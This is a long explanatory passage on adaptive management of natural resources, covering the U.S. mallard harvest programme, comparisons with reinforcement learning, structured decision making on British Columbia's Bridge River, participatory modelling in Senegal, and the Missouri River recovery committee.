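Johnson and colleagues also calculated the value of knowing which mallard model was right. They simulated the harvest managers could expect if they knew the right model, and compared it with the harvest under the best fixed strategy for managers who would never find out. If managers had perfect control over hunting and aimed only to maximise the harvest, this knowledge was worth about 90,000 mallards a year, or some $16 million in economic activity. They then limited managers to the hunting seasons actually available and used the objective of the time, which gave the harvest less value whenever the population was likely to fall below a target. The value of knowing the right model dropped to about 20,000 mallards, or $4 million, out of an annual harvest of 1.6 million.

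They admitted to being surprised. The small gain came from only one of the four models, which assumed additive deaths and weak density dependence. Under that model, managers who never learned anything had an expected harvest of 1.32 million, compared with 1.42 million for those who knew the truth. Under the other three, both groups did equally well. The dispute that had divided biologists made little difference to the best decision, given the seasons that managers were willing to consider.

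Deliberate experiments therefore had little to offer. When Johnson and colleagues compared the best active strategy with the passive one in use, the share of mallards that hunters would take differed by less than one percentage point on average, though by up to ten points in some circumstances. They judged that short-term experiments with the rules might still bring significant benefits but were likely to be politically unacceptable. These conclusions depend on the four models. Johnson and colleagues were increasingly worried that none of the models describes what happens to mallards in conditions that nobody has yet observed, in which case the value of finding out could be much higher.

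The surveys can be valuable even if learning which model is right adds little. Managers who knew the right model would still need counts of ducks and ponds before choosing a hunting season. The comparison doesn't measure this benefit, because both groups of simulated managers had the counts.

Managers have since had little variation in regulations to learn from. In the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 12*, biologist Jim Nichols discusses 25 years of liberal regulations. Even a switch to moderate regulations, the next option, would have taught managers little. In 2000 they expected hunters to take 13% of adult male mallards in a liberal season and 11% in a moderate one, and a year's weather can easily hide a difference that small.

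The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has since retired the four weighted mallard models. By the time of its *Adaptive Harvest Management 2024 Hunting Season* (2023), its scientists were using one integrated population model, which combines several kinds of monitoring data. They use it to estimate the effects that the earlier models disagreed about, which are how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly crowding affects breeding. Bayes' rule now updates a range of possible values for these effects instead of four separate weights. Scientists therefore don't have to choose between extremes when the truth may lie in between, but outsiders have a harder time following the competing hypotheses than they would with a table showing which models predicted best.

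### Liberal seasons and fewer mallards

According to Outdoor News, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* led observers to expect liberal rules in all four flyways for 2026–27. In the Atlantic flyway, "liberal" means 60 days of hunting and six ducks a day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duck season regulatory alternatives* also include a moderate season there of 45 days and six ducks a day, a restrictive season of 30 days and three ducks a day, and a closed season.

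The newest data come from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026), which was published in September and informs the rules for 2027–28. According to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), the count of all breeding ducks in the main survey area barely changed, at 33.4 million, but the mallard estimate fell to its lowest in 33 years. In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, Ducks Unlimited still expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons everywhere again.

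That is consistent, because the optimal season depends on the number of ponds as well as ducks, and on how much harvest the model indicates a population of that size can bear. Panellists convened by Ducks Unlimited, a wetland conservation group, attributed the decline to drought and habitat loss and rejected the claim that hunting was responsible. They may well be right, but a long run of liberal seasons is poor evidence that hunting was not responsible, because it leaves few recent years of tighter rules for comparison.

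### When the goal itself is in doubt

The process described so far takes the goal as given. In single-loop learning, managers change their actions as results come in. In *double-loop learning*, they also revise the goals and assumptions behind those actions. The duck programme had to consider revising its goal early, because its formal objective was to maximise the long-run harvest. That objective is easy to put into a formula, and it favours conservation because managers who wipe out a population will have nothing to harvest later.

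Johnson and Pine write that managers came to see the maximum harvest as a poor surrogate for what stakeholders valued, which was taking part in hunting and being satisfied with it. In *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, Johnson and Williams (1999) had already reported some evidence that managers had overestimated how much "achievement-oriented" factors should matter in setting the rules. They considered unresolved value judgments, and the lack of a good way to debate them, the greatest threat to the programme, even though the weights were changing quickly at the time and the technical work seemed to be going well.

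The history of one rule suggests that hunters lose something in a closed season that a harvest total doesn't measure. A strategy that maximises the long-run harvest will sometimes close the season altogether so that a small population can recover. In 2003 the flyway councils, which represent the states, asked the Service to rule out closures whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards, and it agreed. People who wanted only the largest long-run total would have had no reason to ask for this. Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaskan mallards in that population and had to adjust the threshold. Simple subtraction gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed that this would make closures 70% more frequent in two flyways. The Service chose 4.75 million, which kept the strategy's performance as it had been.

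Managers also gave hunters more opportunity in 1997 by adding days and raising the bag limit in the moderate and liberal season options. South Dakota and Nebraska have tried a two-tier system, in which hunters choose between two sets of rules, and have interviewed participants about their motives. The states are using these trials to look for effects on people that duck counts don't measure.

A model of hunters that Richard Berl and colleagues presented to the programme's working group in 2023 shows how the two goals differ. It has separate rates at which people take up hunting, continue, stop and return. If nothing else changes, they expect the number of active hunters to keep falling and the harvest to fall with it, while the number of ducks rises. Managers who care only about the sustainable harvest will see a duck population that could support more hunting, while those who care about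 participation will see a failing programme.

Even so, the second loop is only partly complete. In its report for the 2025 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still listed maximum long-term harvest as the basic objective for mid-continent and western mallards. For four other kinds of duck in the Atlantic flyway, the aim is 98% of the maximum. Managers have revised their understanding of the goal, its constraints and the actions they can choose from, but the formula for the harvest objective has changed much less. Replacing it would require measures of satisfaction and participation, predictions of how the rules affect them, and surveys to check those predictions.

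Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, use the duck programme as their main example and regret that such revisions usually happen ad hoc. They want managers to pause the yearly cycle at intervals and review each part against evidence. Managers might drop an available action they never choose. If two models lead to the same strategy, one is enough. If all the models keep predicting the observed counts poorly, the set probably lacks a good one and needs new models. These tests are fairly easy to apply because they use records the yearly cycle already produces.

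Goals are harder to revise than predictions. Alligator managers in Florida first aimed to prevent a decline. After alligators multiplied and the public began complaining about them, the managers switched to keeping numbers within 25% of their 1980s level. The complaints showed, as alligator counts alone could not, that people's priorities had changed, or perhaps that the original goal had never captured them.

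Williams and Brown describe a more ambitious technique, which treats objectives as hypotheses too. Stakeholders propose several objectives, managers combine them using weights, and monitoring data update those weights along with the weights of the system models. The technique assumes a statistical link between how the system works and which objective is appropriate. This can make sense, for example when people want to protect a population strictly if it is fragile and hunt it freely if it is robust, because evidence of fragility is then a reason to move towards the stricter goal. But if two groups would still disagree after learning everything about the ducks, no such link exists, and the calculation would make one side's values look like a finding. Managers then have to ask people what they want, using methods for working with stakeholders rather than Bayes' rule.

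### Changing the institutions

In *triple-loop learning*, people revise the institutions that make the decisions. This follows Johnson and Pine, who place the third loop in the structure of governance, whereas Williams and Brown describe it as reconsidering underlying values and beliefs. Under either definition, it is more demanding than single- or double-loop learning.

The duck programme needs it because hunting and habitat come under different authorities. The Service regulates the harvest, and the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, an agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, conserves wetlands through partnerships. Harvest managers have sought the maximum harvest, while the Plan has set targets for the size of duck populations. It would make sense to decide on harvest and habitat together, because a wetland that raises twice as many ducks changes how many ducks hunters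 can shoot, and the income and support hunters provide affect how much wetland anyone can conserve.

A 2012 revision of the Plan called for that. People set up working groups and bridging organisations, but Johnson and Pine report that fundamental restructuring has not followed and describe triple-loop learning here as "largely aspirational". They regard the programme as one of the most technically sophisticated in the world, so weak science is unlikely to explain its difficulty with the third loop. Disagreement about how institutions change may be part of the problem. Johnson, Case and Humburg (2016), in *Learning and adaptation in waterfowl conservation*, contrast people who want planning and accountability with people who expect solutions to emerge from creativity and risk-taking, and suggest that wildlife managers may favour planning too much.

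By December 2023 the programme's members were discussing whether it could carry on as it was. At a meeting in San Diego, Scott Boomer, who coordinates the Harvest Management Working Group, and Fred Johnson, who had helped to build the programme, gave a talk entitled "An emerging crisis for AHM" (adaptive harvest management). According to the group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report*, they argued that after the success with mallards, managers developed one decision framework after another for other ducks, and the programme grew until it was rigid. This left it vulnerable to shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, budget cuts and the loss of technical staff. They took the pattern from Holling's later work, which described systems that grow, become brittle, collapse and reorganise. They urged the group to prepare for the collapse phase and use it to make changes.

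Other speakers reported that operating funds for the branch that flies the surveys had fallen 21% since 2015. The Service had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier, and almost no substitutes if one fell ill. Crews had not flown the main survey in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic, so scientists had to fill the gap with predictions from the models that the survey is meant to test. Flyway representatives complained about planned cuts to monitoring, and those from the Atlantic flyway said the partnership between the states and the Service was "in a state of disrepair".

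Timing was another grievance. Managers originally chose the season after seeing that spring's survey. Since a 2013 change in procedure, they have chosen it earlier, using the previous year's counts, so the 2026 counts inform the 2027–28 season. When drought struck the breeding grounds in 2021, biologists in the Mississippi flyway doubted that a liberal season was appropriate for the following year, but nobody had settled when changing the rules would be justified or how to do it. Most of the discussion groups in San Diego wanted the old timing back, though some members thought administrative bottlenecks might prevent this.

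Climate change is a deeper problem, because the duck models assume that ponds will vary roughly as they did in the past. The Atlantic representatives doubted it made sense to optimise over an endless future when they could not trust projections for the next 30 years. One team had begun to calculate strategies that change over time. For mallards, it found, perhaps surprisingly, that the best policy was more liberal in futures where ponds were more sensitive to the climate.

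The participants unanimously wanted to keep cooperation between state, federal and tribal partners, with a clear consensus for also keeping explicit objectives, alternatives, models and monitoring. They were willing to negotiate over the complexity of the process, the timing of decisions, the set of seasons to choose from and even who governs. Some said they should have considered several species from the start, run more experiments and tied the agency's budget to its monitoring commitments. The participants were unwilling to give up annual monitoring, but they did not control the money for it.

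In August 2026, an institutional change came from outside the working group. The Department of the Interior announced in *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) that the Service would set the conditions for each season by memorandum instead of writing new federal regulations every year. The Service will continue to review biological data. The department said the change would cut red tape and give states, tribes and hunters more predictability, but it based none of this justification on what the programme had learned about ducks or hunters. The change may relieve one of the bottlenecks that managers complained about, but it leaves hunting and habitat under separate authorities.

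### Learning without explicit hypotheses

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that includes the training of chatbots on human ratings, also improves decisions through experience. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, find that it poses nearly the same problem as adaptive management. In both, a decision maker observes the state of a system, acts, receives a reward and observes the new state. The aim in both is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. The duck programme's yearly table, which matches a season to each combination of ducks and ponds, is such a policy.

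Active and passive management also have a parallel in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning system tries out actions during training to discover what they lead to, then stops experimenting during evaluation and applies what it has learned. Chapman and colleagues note that managers, too, usually prefer the passive approach when the stakes are high.

The two methods differ in what they learn. Adaptive managers use experience to decide between descriptions of the system, and then derive a policy from the descriptions they trust most. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the computer adjusts the policy directly, making actions that led to high rewards more likely, and never has to predict how many ducks there will be. Experienced managers sometimes work in a similar way. If the duck population fell sharply last year, they may tighten the rules without consulting any equation. (Other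 forms of reinforcement learning do build a model, and these are closer to adaptive management.)

Reinforcement learning is attractive because adaptive management's mathematics works poorly for complicated systems. On the Tallapoosa River, below the Harris Dam, the formal analysis had to reduce fish, boating, electricity and water temperature to three states of the system and four patterns of flow. Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could use a much more detailed description. For ducks, it might account for land use, climate shifts and extreme weather, and set closures that vary by place and date as well as a single quota. They do not claim it would solve the problem of a changing environment, which remains hard for both fields.

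This kind of learning system needs a great deal of experience. Researchers used one design for 49 Atari video games and matched a professional player at most of them, but only after millions of decisions. American duck managers have made about thirty decisions since 1995, so the computer would have to practise on historical records or in a simulator. Records contain little information about the results of seasons that managers never opened, and long runs of liberal seasons make that gap worse. A simulator can supply any season, but its designers must first decide whether hunting deaths are additive or compensatory. They then build those hypotheses into the simulator, where fewer people may look for them. Policies learned in simulation also tend to fail when reality differs even slightly, so researchers train on many varied simulators at once.

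If designers include rival hypotheses among those simulators, they may get a policy that performs acceptably under all of them, as in robust decision making, without learning which is right. With the four mallard models, biologists could look at the weights and debate why those of the compensatory models had collapsed in a year, and whether the calculation had left out some of the error. A model-free policy produces no such weights. If it recommends a restrictive season, managers may be unable to tell whether the reason is pond conditions, the effect of hunting or an accident of training. Chapman and colleagues warn that people are less able to query such a policy than a model-based one, and that this can hide bias and make it harder to check that the rules comply with the law. They mention methods for explaining learned policies as a partial remedy, but expect the difficulty to be worst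 in complex systems, where model-free learning is most attractive.

The second loop also becomes harder. In the duck programme, predictions about ducks are separate from the value people place on the harvest. If managers decide to pursue participation instead, they can keep what they know about mallard survival, add a model of hunters and calculate a new strategy. A model-free policy blends the two. The computer has learned which actions earned the old reward, so a new goal generally means training it again. Somebody still has to define the reward, the possible actions and the features of the world that count. Chapman and colleagues call this "world-making" and point out that the choices will reflect the values of whoever makes them, which may increasingly be a technology company instead of a public agency.

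They also ask who would be at fault if a learned policy led to a bad outcome, especially if the policy kept changing while in use. When mallard managers make a mistake, an investigator can look up that year's weights to see which hypothesis they relied on, then judge whether the evidence justified it. With a model-free policy, the investigator would have a record of states, actions and rewards, and would have to reconstruct the reasons for the actions.

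## How stakeholder processes handle disagreement about goals

Managers can use duck counts to learn how much a liberal hunting season reduces the population, but not how much a day's hunting is worth to someone who would rather watch the ducks. Scientists can represent a dispute about effects as competing models of the system, as they did in Delaware Bay, but a dispute about values needs another procedure, such as the multi-criteria decision analysis that Johnson and Pine suggest.

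Both kinds of dispute can arise over the same river. BC Hydro, the electricity company of British Columbia, runs a dam on the province's Lower Bridge River. For years it released no continuous flow, which left the first four kilometres below the dam essentially dry. Fisheries regulators began to object in the late 1980s. In *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options*, Failing, Horn and Higgins (2004) describe how eight years of litigation and research ended in a settlement to release three cubic metres of water a second until officials approved a long-term plan.

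Everyone agreed that more water would cover more of the river bed, but they disagreed about whether it would produce more fish. Under the "High Good" hypothesis, the number of young salmon and related fish rises with the area of wet river bed. Under "Low Good", extra water makes the river faster, murkier and about 2°C colder in the growing season, and the harm to the habitat can outweigh the gain in area. BC Hydro's studies explained only about half the variation in fish density, so an experiment was needed to find out which hypothesis was right. Even with a perfect forecast of fish numbers, people would still have to decide how much electricity to give up for more fish.

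### From positions to objectives

People can use structured decision making to work through both disputes. Trainers teach its steps with the acronym PrOACT, which stands for problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences and trade-offs (*MNRC SDM Workshop* slides).

Objectives come before alternatives because people usually arrive with a *position*, such as "release six cubic metres a second", and feel bound to defend it. Johnson and Pine warn that this can paralyse even a mildly controversial process. A facilitator therefore keeps asking why the position matters. The person might answer that this flow would cover more river bed, which would shelter more young salmon and so bring back more adults. If they want the salmon for their own sake, and not as a means to something else, then salmon are a *fundamental objective* and the questions can stop. Finding this objective matters on the Bridge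 River because, if "Low Good" is right, someone who secures six cubic metres a second may end up with fewer salmon. Sometimes the flow is itself a fundamental objective, because somebody wants a flowing river whatever it does for fish.

Next, the group chooses a measure for each objective. Electricity can be measured in gigawatt hours, but the quality of a canoe trip has no natural unit, so people may construct a scale from one to five and describe what each number means. Sometimes they settle for a proxy, something easier to measure that usually rises and falls with what they care about. The area of wet river bed is a proxy for salmon, but under "Low Good" it would rise while the salmon declined.

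Then people invent options. A useful option often combines several actions, and *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice* recommends using a strategy table to organise them into packages. The Bridge River options included five steady water releases, from zero to nine cubic metres a second. Failing and colleagues also treated the experiment itself as an option whose cost had to be justified like any other's. Many participants doubted that it could be, especially once they realised that they would have to forgo other improvements to the fish habitat while the experiment ran, because otherwise nobody could tell which change had helped.

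Experts then predict how each option would perform on each objective, giving probabilities where they are unsure, and enter the results in a *consequence table*. This may settle some of the disagreement. The group can drop any option that is worse than another on every objective, and it can ignore any objective on which all the options perform equally well. The disagreements that remain involve trade-offs between objectives.

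In the process Failing and colleagues describe, stakeholders set the objectives, because these express values. Technical specialists estimate the consequences, but stakeholders help to choose the specialists and set their terms of reference. Both groups take part in the final choice. On the Bridge River, the analysis led the participants to revise the design of the experiment, and they reached consensus on a programme of test flows. They could still change their objectives later, through the double-loop learning that the duck managers found difficult.

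Gregory, Failing and colleagues (2012) report in *Structured Decision Making* that planners used the method at 23 of British Columbia's hydroelectric facilities and reached consensus at all but one. On one river, an Indigenous community and the federal fisheries regulator had both been threatening to go to court, so agreement was far from certain. Still, Gregory and colleagues practise the method themselves, and their figures measure agreement rather than whether fish numbers increased.

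### Three plans for a river

In an invented example of multi-criteria weighting, three plans for a dammed river are each scored from 0 to 100 on fish, power and recreation. Conservationists give fish a weight of 0.6, power users give power 0.6, and both groups give the other two objectives 0.2 each. A group's total for a plan is the sum of the plan's scores, each multiplied by the group's weight for that objective. Plan P scores 90 on fish, 20 on power and 50 on recreation, so the conservationists' total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 68.

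| Plan | Fish | Power | Recreation | Conservationists' total | Power users' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 20 | 50 | 68 | 40 |
| Q | 60 | 70 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| R | 20 | 95 | 55 | 42 | 72 |

Conservationists like P best, and power users like R best. Choosing either favourite would leave the other group much worse off, since conservationists score R 26 points below P and power users score P 32 points below R. Both groups score Q only six points below their favourite, so they can see that Q is a decent compromise without changing their minds or agreeing on the weights. If they did average their weights, Q would come first as long as the conservationists' weights made up between about 23% and 81% of the average, so a long argument about the exact share would be pointless.

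A point on the conservationists' scale measures something different from a point on the power users' scale, so the two sixes do not prove that the groups sacrifice equally.

An option as good as Q may not exist. Suppose the engineers find that Q would score only 45 on fish, 45 on power and 50 on recreation. Each group's total for Q falls to 46. Under Q, the conservationists would now give up 22 points and the power users 26, and neither group likes it much better than giving in to the other side. They can look for something to add to the bargain, such as more efficient turbines or habitat work on another stream. If that fails, somebody with authority has to decide who loses. *Policy support tool*, from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, describes structured decision making as a way to find acceptable solutions and to clarify the values behind "irreducible trade-offs".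 That is a modest aim, and probably the right one, since the process can show the losers what they gave up and why but can't always prevent the loss.

Some stakeholders won't trade one goal for another at all. In a weighted sum, enough electricity can make up for any loss of fish, and people who think it wrong to drive a species to extinction reject that. The group can express their view as a limit instead, such as refusing any plan that scores below 50 on fish. In the original table, this limit removes R before the group adds up any scores. Power users therefore have reason to fight as hard over the limit as they would have over the plan.

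### Who chooses the numbers

Whoever sets the scoring scales can change the outcome, even though the scores look more objective than the weights. Suppose a facilitator rescales the original table so that, on each objective, the worst of the three plans gets 0 and the best gets 100. The plans keep their order on every objective, and both groups keep their weights.

| Plan | Fish | Power | Recreation | Conservationists' total | Power users' total |
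|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Q | 57 | 67 | 100 | 68 | 71 |
| R | 0 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

Q is now everybody's favourite, although nothing about the river has changed. Only the scale has, so plans that differed by ten points on recreation now differ by a hundred. A weight has no meaning until people know the range it applies to. A careful facilitator will ask how much an improvement from the worst plan's recreation to the best plan's would be worth, rather than how important recreation is in general, and will ask again if the scale changes. A careless or partisan facilitator can manufacture agreement by changing the scale without asking again.

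The choice of measure raises a similar problem. "Fish" could mean the total number of fish, the anglers' catch or the survival of the rarest species, and P might do well on only one of these. An objective that nobody proposed effectively has a weight of zero. Dividing the stakeholders into two groups is also a choice, since a conservationist who fishes may weight the objectives differently from one who wants to ban fishing.

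Failing and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by rejecting a single formula for combining the objectives, which they considered unwieldy and too opaque for such a mixed group. Instead, they reported the benefits to fish in natural units alongside the financial cost and let people judge the trade-off directly. This is easy enough with two measures but gets harder as more are added.

### Modelling with the people concerned

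Stakeholders who helped choose the objectives may still distrust the predictions, particularly if the other side's consultants made them. In *participatory modelling*, stakeholders help build the model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) list seven parts of the work: setting the scope, agreeing on goals, formulating the model, checking its data and logic, applying it to the decision, evaluating the results and keeping the process transparent. Any one stakeholder is unlikely to take part in all seven.

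Researchers at CIRAD, a French organisation for agricultural research, developed a form of this called *companion modelling*. They draft a model, take it to the people it describes, revise it in response to their objections and hypotheses, and repeat the process. In *Cormas*, Zaitsev, Vendel and Delay (2023) contrast this with the usual practice, in which researchers contact local people only to collect data. CIRAD built the Cormas simulation software for companion modelling in 1997.

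Researchers have used the simulation software Cormas several times in Senegal. In the Senegal River valley, one team combined Cormas simulations with role-playing games so that local people could help plan land use. In such a game, players might act as herders and farmers and decide where to graze or plant, while the computer calculates the effects on grass and water. A herder who thinks a proposed rule is unworkable can show everyone why by playing a dry year under it. In the village of Thieul, another team used the software to map land and resources with the inhabitants.

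Zaitsev and colleagues have begun a project in the Ferlo, a region of Senegal where most people live by herding. They spent 40 days there and interviewed 45 herders, farmers and local officials. Interviewees described declining trust between villages, poor management of shared pasture, and conflict with nomadic herders who ignored local rules. The team plans a simulation in which herds move across patches of land with different amounts of grass and water. One participant could watch the grass while another watched the groundwater, and they could stop the simulation, return to an earlier moment and try a different rule. The interviews give a clear account of the conflict, but the simulation was still only planned in 2023, so the project has no evidence that simulation eases the conflict.

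Turning what people say into equations is laborious, and Pei and colleagues tried to speed it up with a language model. They gave ChatGPT plain-language descriptions of two hypothetical problems, one about a polluted lake and one about a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market. After a few rounds of human correction, it produced acceptable computer models of both. It also suggested different perspectives that people might take on each problem. But no real stakeholders were involved, and they may not hold the perspectives that ChatGPT suggests. The output could serve as a first draft for stakeholders to criticise, but using it instead of consulting them would defeat the main purpose of participatory modelling.

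### Joining different kinds of knowledge

A river model needs more than one profession, and Metze, Coma-Cros and colleagues (2026), in *The politics of transdisciplinary research*, describe three ways to combine them. In multidisciplinary research, each discipline works on the same problem with its own concepts and methods. In interdisciplinary research, people from different disciplines develop a common language and often combine their data. Transdisciplinary research also includes people from outside universities, whose experience and values help define the problem and design a solution.

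The technical committee on the Bridge River included scientists, fisheries managers, and local and First Nations experts. Channel surveys and hydraulic models showed how much of the river bed each water release would cover, and biologists considered how colder, faster water would affect young fish. The committee combined these contributions in a short formula, in which the number of young fish leaving the river depends on the area and quality of their habitat. There was little dispute about area, so members could see from the formula that they disagreed about quality, and that an experiment should test it.

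A family's memory of where people fished before a dam was built may suggest a hypothesis about flow that scientists can test. It may also explain why the place matters to the family, which belongs in the discussion of objectives. If scientists accept only testable knowledge from outsiders, they will miss much of what outsiders can offer.

Moallemi, Zare and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge co-production for decision-making in human-natural systems under uncertainty*, compared 50 cases of joint work between researchers and others in 26 countries. They identified four broad strategies: looking for new ways to reach robust and fair decisions, working across connected systems such as water and energy, concentrating on inclusive participation and learning together, and getting results into practice. They scored the projects' intentions and capacity, not their outcomes, so the strategies describe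 current practice but don't show which of them works.

### The Missouri River committee

The Missouri River Recovery Implementation Committee is about as representative as such a body can be. Congress authorised it in 2007 to advise the Army Corps of Engineers on recovering three species: the pallid sturgeon, a fish that can live for 60 years, and two birds, the interior least tern and the piping plover. The committee followed nearly 20 years of litigation and legislation over the river, according to Mac and Palmer (2020) in *Stakeholder Involvement in Natural Resource Decisions*. Some grievances were older. ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, reports that an earlier federal dam-building programme had forced tribes to relocate and deprived them of huge areas of land.

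A drafting team of 40 people from states, tribes and other interests negotiated for eight months before agreeing on a charter for the Missouri River committee, according to ICT's *Missouri River states, tribes and stakeholders reach charter agreement*. RESOLVE's *Missouri River Recovery Implementation Committee* lists 75 stakeholders, including eight states, 29 tribes, federal agencies and 16 kinds of interest, among them farming, shipping, flood control and conservation. RESOLVE, which facilitated the meetings from 2009 to 2025, says the members adopted more than 245 recommendations by consensus.

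Mac and Palmer found that this diversity helped the committee examine how river operations affect people and local economies, but made the technical problems of saving the sturgeon harder to communicate. In 2010 the committee approved an independent science panel. By 2020, the National Center for Environmental Conflict Resolution's *Missouri River Independent Advisory Panel* listed the panel's expertise as river ecology, hydrology, statistics, economics, sociology, sturgeon, shorebirds and tribal cultural knowledge. Committee members trusted the panel, which backed a new adaptive management plan in 2011. According to the US Geological Survey's *Missouri River Recovery Implementation Committee (MRRIC) and Adaptive Management*, the panel wanted a systematic study of how federal actions might harm the species before anyone wrote the plan. Federal, state and university experts produced five reports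 on the sturgeon, and these became the foundation of the plan.

Mac and Palmer report that some members also worked outside the committee, turning to legislation at two key points to limit what the recovery programme could do. Congress did restrict the programme more than once in those years. After severe flooding in the summer of 2011, the Missouri congressman Blaine Luetkemeyer persuaded the House to cut funding for a study of how to restore the river's ecosystem. The St. Louis Beacon's *Lawmakers slash Missouri River ecosystem plans in name of flood control* (2011) quoted him as saying that human life mattered more than environmental projects. ICT's *Tribes dealt setback in Missouri River recovery discussions* reported that Congress then barred the Corps from paying for the study in 2012. A Corps official told ICT that the study had been unique in including tribal experience and traditional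 knowledge. Hollingsworth (2014), in *Funding for Missouri River study again stripped*, reported that the ban was in its third year. Conservationists wanted the study, while farming and levee groups strongly disliked it.

Congress intervened again with *Public Law 115–270* (2018), which stopped the Corps from building any more "interception-rearing complexes", shallow areas meant to help newly hatched sturgeon survive, until the Corps had reported on their effects on navigation, flood control and the sturgeon. DCReport's campaigning article *Missouri Lawmakers Block Army Corps Effort to Save Pallid Sturgeon Hatchlings* (2019) says that the barge industry's trade association opposed the sites because they could hinder navigation. Both interventions fit Mac and Palmer's description, but that alone does not show that committee members were behind them.

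Part of each dispute was factual. The St. Louis Beacon noted that many analysts expected restoration to lessen future flooding, which contradicts the idea that Congress had to choose between wildlife and safety. People can also measure how a shallow area affects barges. The Corps had built two such areas by then. By forbidding more, Congress limited the risk to shipping but left scientists with fewer sites where they could measure that risk.

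Walker (2015), the rivers director of an environmental group, served on the committee for three years and left in disgust. The charter required unanimous support for every substantive recommendation at two consecutive meetings, about three months apart, so any member could veto one. Walker could not name one recommendation from those years that had really moved the recovery forward, and believed that some members had lobbied Congress to cut its funding. This account is hard to reconcile with RESOLVE's 245 recommendations, but both may be right, because recommendations that pass when every member has a veto will tend to ask little of anyone.

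Walker wanted majority voting, with most of the votes going to environmental and tribal members and everyone else only advising them. That would produce bolder recommendations, but it would also give farmers and barge operators even more reason to take their case to Congress.

Walker made a better point, that unanimity can work only if everyone has something to lose when talks fail. In British Columbia, BC Hydro faced the threat of litigation and an unclear regulatory position, so it had reason to bargain. On the Missouri, people who were content with the river could keep it as it was by refusing to agree. This may explain the different results better than any difference in how well the processes represented people. Johnson and Pine conclude that participation is necessary but not sufficient, and that a formal process must be able to withstand "political end-runs". But no committee can bind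 Congress, and a farmer who lobbies an elected representative is also using a democratic process.

### Advice or shared authority

The Missouri committee advises the Corps, which makes the decisions. Johnson and Pine think this is the right arrangement and call the stakeholders' role "strictly advisory". Officials have to answer for the results, and when several bodies share authority, accountability erodes and learning stalls. Johnson and Pine have seen officials hand decisions over to stakeholders, sometimes without meaning to. They still think advisers have influence, because stakeholders largely define the problem, the objectives and the actions worth considering. The Bridge River process was similar. Even if its participants agreed on a plan, it still needed authorisation from the province's Comptroller of Water Rights and the agreement of the federal fisheries department.

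In *co-management*, officials share decisions with people who use the resource or live with it. *Integrating Diverse Stakeholder Knowledge*, a chapter on recreational fisheries, describes a continuum from control by an outside authority, with minimal input from stakeholders, to self-government by stakeholders. It also distinguishes taking part in producing knowledge from taking part in decisions. For example, an agency might let villagers help build every part of a model but give them no say in how it is used.

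The case for sharing authority is strongest where officials can't carry out a decision alone. For example, a boundary around a plot won't keep out many cattle if the herders think it illegitimate. In Senegal's Ferlo region, the Water and Forest services originally controlled both the protected reserves and the tree-planting plots of the Great Green Wall, an African project to hold back the desert. Zaitsev and colleagues report that few of the replanted trees succeeded and that the project caused social conflict. They also report that a new initiative in 2021 promised more attention to local conditions and participation. They suspect that informal groups of villages could manage the land effectively, but have yet to test this.

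Some participants also have a claim to govern, which the word "stakeholder" tends to obscure. Gregory and colleagues mention an Indigenous community in western Canada that adopted its own guidelines for structured decision making and uses them to frame its negotiations with the provincial and federal governments in its territory. The community therefore chose the procedure for these negotiations rather than advising on someone else's.

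Johnson and Pine concede part of this. They limit their advice to formal regulation and say that overlapping roles can be useful in co-management, where relationships need to be flexible. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether one body has both the legal authority and the practical means to act. An advisory process keeps responsibility clear when one body has both, but a body that lacks either may lose the cooperation it depends on if it insists on its authority. The remaining dispute is about values, specifically whether an agency that could decide alone owes the people affected a share in the decision. AI companies face the same question when they invite the public to help write a model's principles but keep the final say.

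### Power inside the process

Critics argue that participation can disguise who is really in charge. Metze and colleagues distinguish *puzzling*, in which people explore a problem together, from *powering over*, in which someone uses authority to get a particular solution. They argue that powering over happens even in processes that organisers design to prevent it, and often without anyone intending it. They describe six ways in which it happens:

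- People value practical solutions more than critical questions.
- Short-term problems crowd out long-term ones.
- A fixed project plan leaves no room to change direction.
- Organisers prefer professionals to ordinary citizens.
- Measurement displaces meaning.
- Researchers turn to publishing results when they should still be working with participants.

On the Missouri River, Walker received more than 1,000 emails and 600 documents in three years and thought that keeping up properly would be nearly a full-time job. A lobbyist or company lawyer can do that work as part of the job, but a volunteer cannot. At one meeting in May 2015, the 117 people present included 25 from the Corps and seven tribal members. That was only one meeting, but it shows that reserving a seat for each of 29 tribes does not guarantee that every tribe will be represented.

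A consequence table can have a similar effect, because losses that people can measure get their own columns while other losses may appear only in a footnote. Whoever decides which beliefs are plausible enough to become system models also has power, and there may never be a vote on that decision.

Metze and colleagues base their account on their own experience, workshops with other researchers and ten replies to a survey at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. They then discussed the findings with wider groups of academics. This is enough to identify ways in which power enters a process, but not to say how common they are. The citizens whom professionals were said to be overriding did not take part in the survey. Moallemi and colleagues' comparison of 50 cases gives the criticism some independent support. They thought the cases needed to improve in five areas, including power relationships,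 the diversity of participants and the inclusiveness of governance.

Metze and colleagues propose *powering with* participants, which means stopping at critical moments to ask questions such as who considers a problem urgent and whether the research allows for more than one timescale. These are good questions, but an organiser can ask them sincerely and still control the budget and the agenda.

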